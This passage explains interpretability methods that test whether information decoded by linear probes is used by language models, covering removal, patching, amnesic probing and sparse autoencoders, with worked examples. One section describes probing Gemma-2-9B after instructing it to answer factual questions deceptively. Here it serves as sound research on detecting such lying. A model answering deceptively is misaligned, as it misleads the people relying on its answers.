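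On this account, training only to predict text could readily select states that are about grammar. It is harder to show that such training selects states about the world outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière think text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, mainly in closed domains such as board games, where tracking the position of the pieces helps to predict the next move. Their main argument concerns further training that rewards factual accuracy, since success then depends on how the world is. A probe could therefore identify true statements equally well in a text predictor and in a chatbot built from it, even if only the chatbot's training gave its activations the function of tracking truth.

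## Experiments on whether networks use what probes find

Most accounts of representation require a system to use the information in a state, and researchers can test for use more directly than for a history of selection. They can train a network on a task that doesn't need a property and check whether a probe can still find the property. They can also change the activations of a trained network and measure the effect on the output. In some of these experiments the output depends on the direction a probe found, but in others it hardly does.

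In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one network they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on as many pairs of mixed tenses. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63 percent, but whether tense had varied in training again made little difference.

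This result is relevant to choosing an observer for usable information. The probe and the classifier on top of each network's sentence vectors both had one hidden layer. A researcher who chose a predictive family to match the classifier's form would therefore find plenty of usable information about tense, even though the classifier did not need tense for its task.

### Removing and patching one direction

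Suppose that an activation has two numbers, and that a probe for grammatical number reads its component along v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. A positive component means plural. A plural subject has the activation h = (3, 1), so the component is

hᵀv = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

Removal subtracts that much of v:

h − (hᵀv)v = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

The component along v is now zero, and the rest of the activation is unchanged. The researcher runs the remaining layers on the altered activation and compares the output with the original output.

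Patching puts in a value from another run. The researcher gives the network a sentence with a singular subject, records its activation h*, and finds a component along v of, say, −1.4. The plural subject then gets that component in place of its own:

h + (h*ᵀv − hᵀv)v = (3, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, −2.2)

Many studies patch the whole activation, which also transfers everything else that differs between the two inputs.

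Suppose two parts of the next layer take the activation as input. One adds the two numbers to get a score for "are" over "is". The other multiplies the first number by 0.8 and the second by −0.6, then adds the results.

| | Activation | Component along v | Score for "are" over "is" | Other part's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| After removal | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
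| After patching | (0.6, −2.2) | −1.4 | −1.6 | 1.8 |

In general, removal changes the reading of a part with weights u by −(hᵀv)(uᵀv). A probe's accuracy depends on how hᵀv varies with the property, but the effect on the network also depends on uᵀv, which the probe's accuracy doesn't measure and which is zero for the other part in the table. Real layers are nonlinear, so the formula gives only the immediate effect, and researchers have to run the network to find the full effect.

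### Amnesic probing

One probe seldom finds every direction that predicts a property. So in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe did hardly better than always giving the most common label. They used this method on BERT's final activations, which have 768 dimensions, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

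| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
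| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removing the property. The result for dependency labels is weak evidence that the network uses them, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 did almost as much damage.

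BERT's input here included the words it was predicting, which makes the task close to copying. When the researchers hid those words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly for predicting hidden words. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT had finished using them before the final layer. Only the output layer uses the final layer's representations, so a property that is useless there could still have been useful in earlier layers.

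In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on a task that requires information about the subject's grammatical number. BERT had to choose between "goes" and "go" for a hidden verb in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". For nouns and visible verbs, the information about number usable by a linear observer was near its maximum at every layer. At the hidden verb's position, there was none before the first layer, but it was near its maximum by the middle layers.

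Erasing grammatical number from BERT's representations showed that the model used the number information that probes could decode. Erasing it from the subject harmed agreement up to layer 8, while erasing it from the masked verb's position harmed agreement only in the last few layers. In later layers, the loss in accuracy closely followed the loss of decodable information.

The directions that encode number were different for nouns and verbs, and removing the verb directions from a noun did no harm. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together extracted almost all the information about number, yet removing the directions it had found made little difference at the hidden verb. This complicates the choice of observer, because a linear predictive family contains every possible direction, while the layers that read a particular word depend on only some of them.

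Lasri and colleagues say that a network can use information only if it is extractable, citing the data processing inequality. But that inequality limits what the network can use to the mutual information, which can exceed what a linear probe can extract. In the earlier exclusive-or example, a nonlinear layer uses information that a linear probe can't extract at all.

### Chameleon-7B and its relatives

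The contrast between decoding and use looks most extreme in Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that processes text and images with one shared vocabulary. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on images had changed how such models reason about text. They subtracted the average vector of Chameleon's image tokens from that of its text tokens, and removed the resulting direction while the model answered text-only questions.

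In one task, the model followed written navigation instructions and judged whether they led back to the starting point. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on this task from 42.0 to 14.4 percent but raised accuracy at evaluating logical expressions such as "True and not False" by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 6 or 7 lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points, compared with at most 6 points at any single layer before layer 5 and none at layer 20. A probe scored 1.000 at all 32 layers.

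However, the probe only had to distinguish navigation questions from logical expressions. Words like "left" and "forward" are enough for that, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the perfect score is not evidence about spatial information. They also trained probes on navigation questions alone. At layer 5, a probe could tell whether a path ended ahead of or behind its start with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 67 percent for always giving the more common answer. The direction they had removed was a poor predictor of whether a path ended ahead or behind.

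A probe restricted to the removed direction gives a fairer comparison. It separated the two kinds of question perfectly at layer 5 and averaged 68 percent in the second half of the network. By that measure, decoding and use coincide only loosely in Chameleon, because decoding along the direction stayed high well past the layers where removal did the most damage. Random directions also did nearly as well in the early layers.

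Losing track of position wouldn't by itself explain the accuracy of 14.4 percent, because navigation questions have two possible answers and a model could get about half of them right by guessing. Chameleon scored below that even before the intervention. Removing the direction must have produced answers that were systematically wrong or that the scoring didn't recognize. Accuracy on logical expressions was preserved, which is evidence against a general breakdown, and removing any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. These results clearly show that the network depends on this direction for navigation questions, but they are weaker evidence that the direction carries spatial information.

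In two other models, how well a direction separated the two kinds of question did not match the effect of removing it. BAGEL interprets and generates images by separate routes. A probe on its interpretation direction separated the two kinds of question with 73 percent accuracy, but removing the direction did not selectively harm performance on spatial questions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction that mattered to later layers separated them with only 54 percent accuracy at layer 8, where random directions averaged 82.5 percent. Removing it from the early layers lowered accuracy on questions about colored objects from 81 to 53 percent but did not harm performance on a logic task.

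In a third model, Emu3, a probe recovered with 90 percent accuracy whether the path ended ahead or behind, but the model answered only 12 to 18 percent of the same navigation questions correctly. A probe trained on Emu3's activations could therefore extract much more of this information than the model's own later layers did.

### Readable early, usable later

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked decoding and use at eight points in the training of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on four families of tasks. Xun measured how well a linear probe could read the correct label, how well the model's own answer score separated the labels, and how much that score changed when Xun added the probe's direction to the activation. The first two are ranking scores, for which guessing gives 0.5.

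Probes scored at least 0.99 for every model after 1,000 training steps. The largest model's own answers started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. Adding the probe's direction had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it disappeared by step 16,000.

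In these data the causal effect never reliably appears, although the subtitle of *Lagged Coupling* says that representations become readable "before they become causal". The model's ability to answer does appear late. Repeating the experiment on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave the same pattern with smaller differences, and Xun rates that support as weak.

Finding no effect is also weaker evidence for large models, because random variation in the measurement grew about eightfold with size. In the two largest models, it exceeded the biggest effect found anywhere in the study. A probe's direction may also be the wrong one to add. A linear classifier's weights partly serve to cancel noise, so they need not point from one class to the other, and Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided probe weights for this reason. Suppose an activation's first number is a signal plus noise and its second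 is the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. Adding the probe's direction would then lower the second number, although the two classes differ only in the first.

Xun's second measure comes close to treating the fixed later layers as the observer, since it measures how much information the existing network extracts from its activations. Early in training the network extracts almost none, while a linear observer already extracts nearly all of it. Both results are valid, but an ordinary probing study would show only the linear one.

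### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

A direction may mix several things, only some of which affect the output. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active for this input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognizable property, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

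Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model that they instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. A probe direction w separated true statements from false ones with a ranking score of 0.98. The probe's reading breaks up into features:

wᵀh ≈ Σ fᵢ(wᵀdᵢ)

A feature therefore contributes to the probe's output through its alignment with the probe, wᵀdᵢ, and its strength, fᵢ. The researchers ranked features by alignment alone, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in each feature. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped.

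| Removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | Not reported |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

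The features most aligned with the probe moved its reading three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many of the model's answers. The paper's title refers to this separation. But the table also contains good evidence of agreement between the probe and the model. Removing the whole probe direction changed the model's answers, and so did removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's reading. The researchers chose those 16 without looking at the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the failure was in the alignment ranking, which ignored how active each feature is. Usable information takes activity into account, because it averages over the activations that actually occur.

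In a closer look at 800 statements, removing the direction changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the removal did not make the model honest. The direction affects how readily the model says "True", but this does not show that the model uses the statement's truth to answer.

The results are again clearer for grammatical number. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found features for plural nouns in Pythia-70M, a very small model. When they removed these features from the subject of a phrase like "the men in the park", the model continued with a singular verb, and the reverse change produced a plural verb. Features for singular nouns had less effect. They concluded that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b,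 gave similar results.

Pythia-70M also had features that marked plural nouns but did not affect the verb, so only some of its plural features were both decodable and used. A probe with two labels would give nearly the same result whether the model marked only plurals or had separate marks for singular and plural. The difference matters in the later layers, which treat a noun without a plural mark as singular. Removing the mark from a plural noun therefore makes these layers treat it as singular, rather than leaving its number unspecified.

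### When removal takes too much

Removing a property can also remove whatever correlates with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that this can happen even when part of the activation is dedicated to that property and predicts it perfectly.

Suppose that a network predicts people's professions, and that the first number in an activation reflects gender and the second reflects profession. Gender and profession are correlated, so eight people in ten have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while the others have (3, −1) or (−3, 1). The network uses only the second number and is always right. A probe for gender could use the first number alone, which would put its boundary at a distance of 1 from the nearest points. But a common type of probe is trained to place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points,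 so it would use the direction (1, 1)/√2, which weights both numbers equally and increases that distance to √2.

Removing that direction turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). The network then does no better than chance for eight people in ten, so its accuracy falls from 100 to 60 percent. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the network had used gender.

Kumar and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They trained text classifiers on data in which a property, such as the presence of negation words, never varied, so using it could not improve the classifiers' predictions. They then repeatedly removed the property using probes trained on data where it correlated with the task label. A classifier that detected contradictions between sentences fell to chance accuracy at every level of correlation they tried. Two classifiers for Twitter messages fell below 60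 percent accuracy.

This casts some doubt on the large effects in the BERT table. Elazar and colleagues tested for the problem by giving BERT the correct labels back after removal and retraining its output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92 percent for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74 percent, so removing those labels had also removed other information. The test is lenient, because giving BERT the labels without removing anything also raised its accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Lasri and colleagues' swap of noun and verb directions is better evidence against general damage, though it can't rule out the loss of something that correlates with number in nouns.

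Kumar and colleagues propose checking any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property. Both of the methods they tested failed. They also propose a score based on examples that break the correlation:

spuriousness = | 1 − accuracy / accuracy of a clean classifier |

Both accuracies apply only to those examples. On artificial data, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of editing the property in the text itself. The score can show that removal went wrong but doesn't repair it. For repair, the paper suggests using pairs of texts that differ only in the property. These pairs take work to write and help only to the extent that they cover the ways the property can appear.

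### Activations the network never computes

An intervention can also produce an activation unlike any that the network normally computes. In Xun's largest model at the first checkpoint, the typical component of an activation along the probe's direction was 0.038, so adding one unit was a push about 26 times that size. By the end of training the typical component was 2.16, and the same push was less than half that size. The harmful effects all occurred early in training, which is consistent with the push being too large. But its size can't be the whole explanation, because Xun compared each effect with the effects of random pushes of equal length.

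Tiwari and colleagues found that the model always still answered "True" or "False" after their interventions. They also compared how much of the activation each intervention removed. The features high in both rankings made up 5.7 percent of the activation's length and the features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9 percent, so the size of the change doesn't explain which set flipped more answers. In Chameleon, Zhang and colleagues scaled random removals to match the size of the real one. Removing their direction from the first eight layers hurt navigation 15.2 points more than logic, and removing the matched random directions produced no such difference. Both comparisons control for the size of the change, but an activation of normal size can still be a combination that the network never produces.

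Patching a whole activation replaces it with one that the network computed in another context. Mehrafarin and Konstas patched activations from Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning into runs where the model answered without reasoning, and 17 percent of them led to a correct answer. For each question, they then averaged the activations that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that had not, and rotated the last activation of the direct run to point in the resulting direction without changing its length. This raised accuracy from 46 to 85 percent, above the 69 percent the model reached by reasoning. Using a single direction for each task, instead of one for each question, gave no improvement.

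The 85 percent shows that the later layers, as observers, can give the right answer more often when they receive suitable activations than they do with the activations they normally get. It doesn't measure what the model could have done alone, because the researchers needed the correct answers to build these directions.

### Copies elsewhere in the network

If two directions both carry a property and the network can rely on either, removing one changes nothing and the property looks unused. Repeatedly removing directions removes linear copies inside a single activation, but misses copies at other words or layers.

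Lasri and colleagues met this problem when they traced how grammatical number reaches the hidden verb. Blocking information from leaving the subject at any single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the direct route from subject to verb over a range of layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and preventing every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information had traveled through other words. An observer limited to the direct route would miss most of what BERT's later layers use.

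Removing more directions can damage more than the targeted property. Zhang and colleagues removed up to 32 directions at a time from BAGEL's interpretation route, but accuracy never fell more on spatial questions than on control questions. With 16 directions removed, it fell by 20 points on spatial questions and by 32 on control questions. Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Canby and others on the conflict between removing all of a property and leaving everything else intact.

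Another check is to restore what was removed. In one Chameleon run, removing the component at layer 5 lowered the score by 13.2 points, and putting it back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of them. But random directions recovered 6.8 points on average, so the recovery is poor evidence that the later layers needed this particular component.

Removing the direction from Emu3's early layers and removing it from the late layers damaged the same tasks to a similar degree. Two stages of a single process fit this result better than the redundant copies that Zhang and colleagues suspect, because a network with two copies could use one after losing the other, so either removal alone should do little damage. When they rebuilt the direction from real photographs instead of random image tokens, the late effect also disappeared, while the early one remained.
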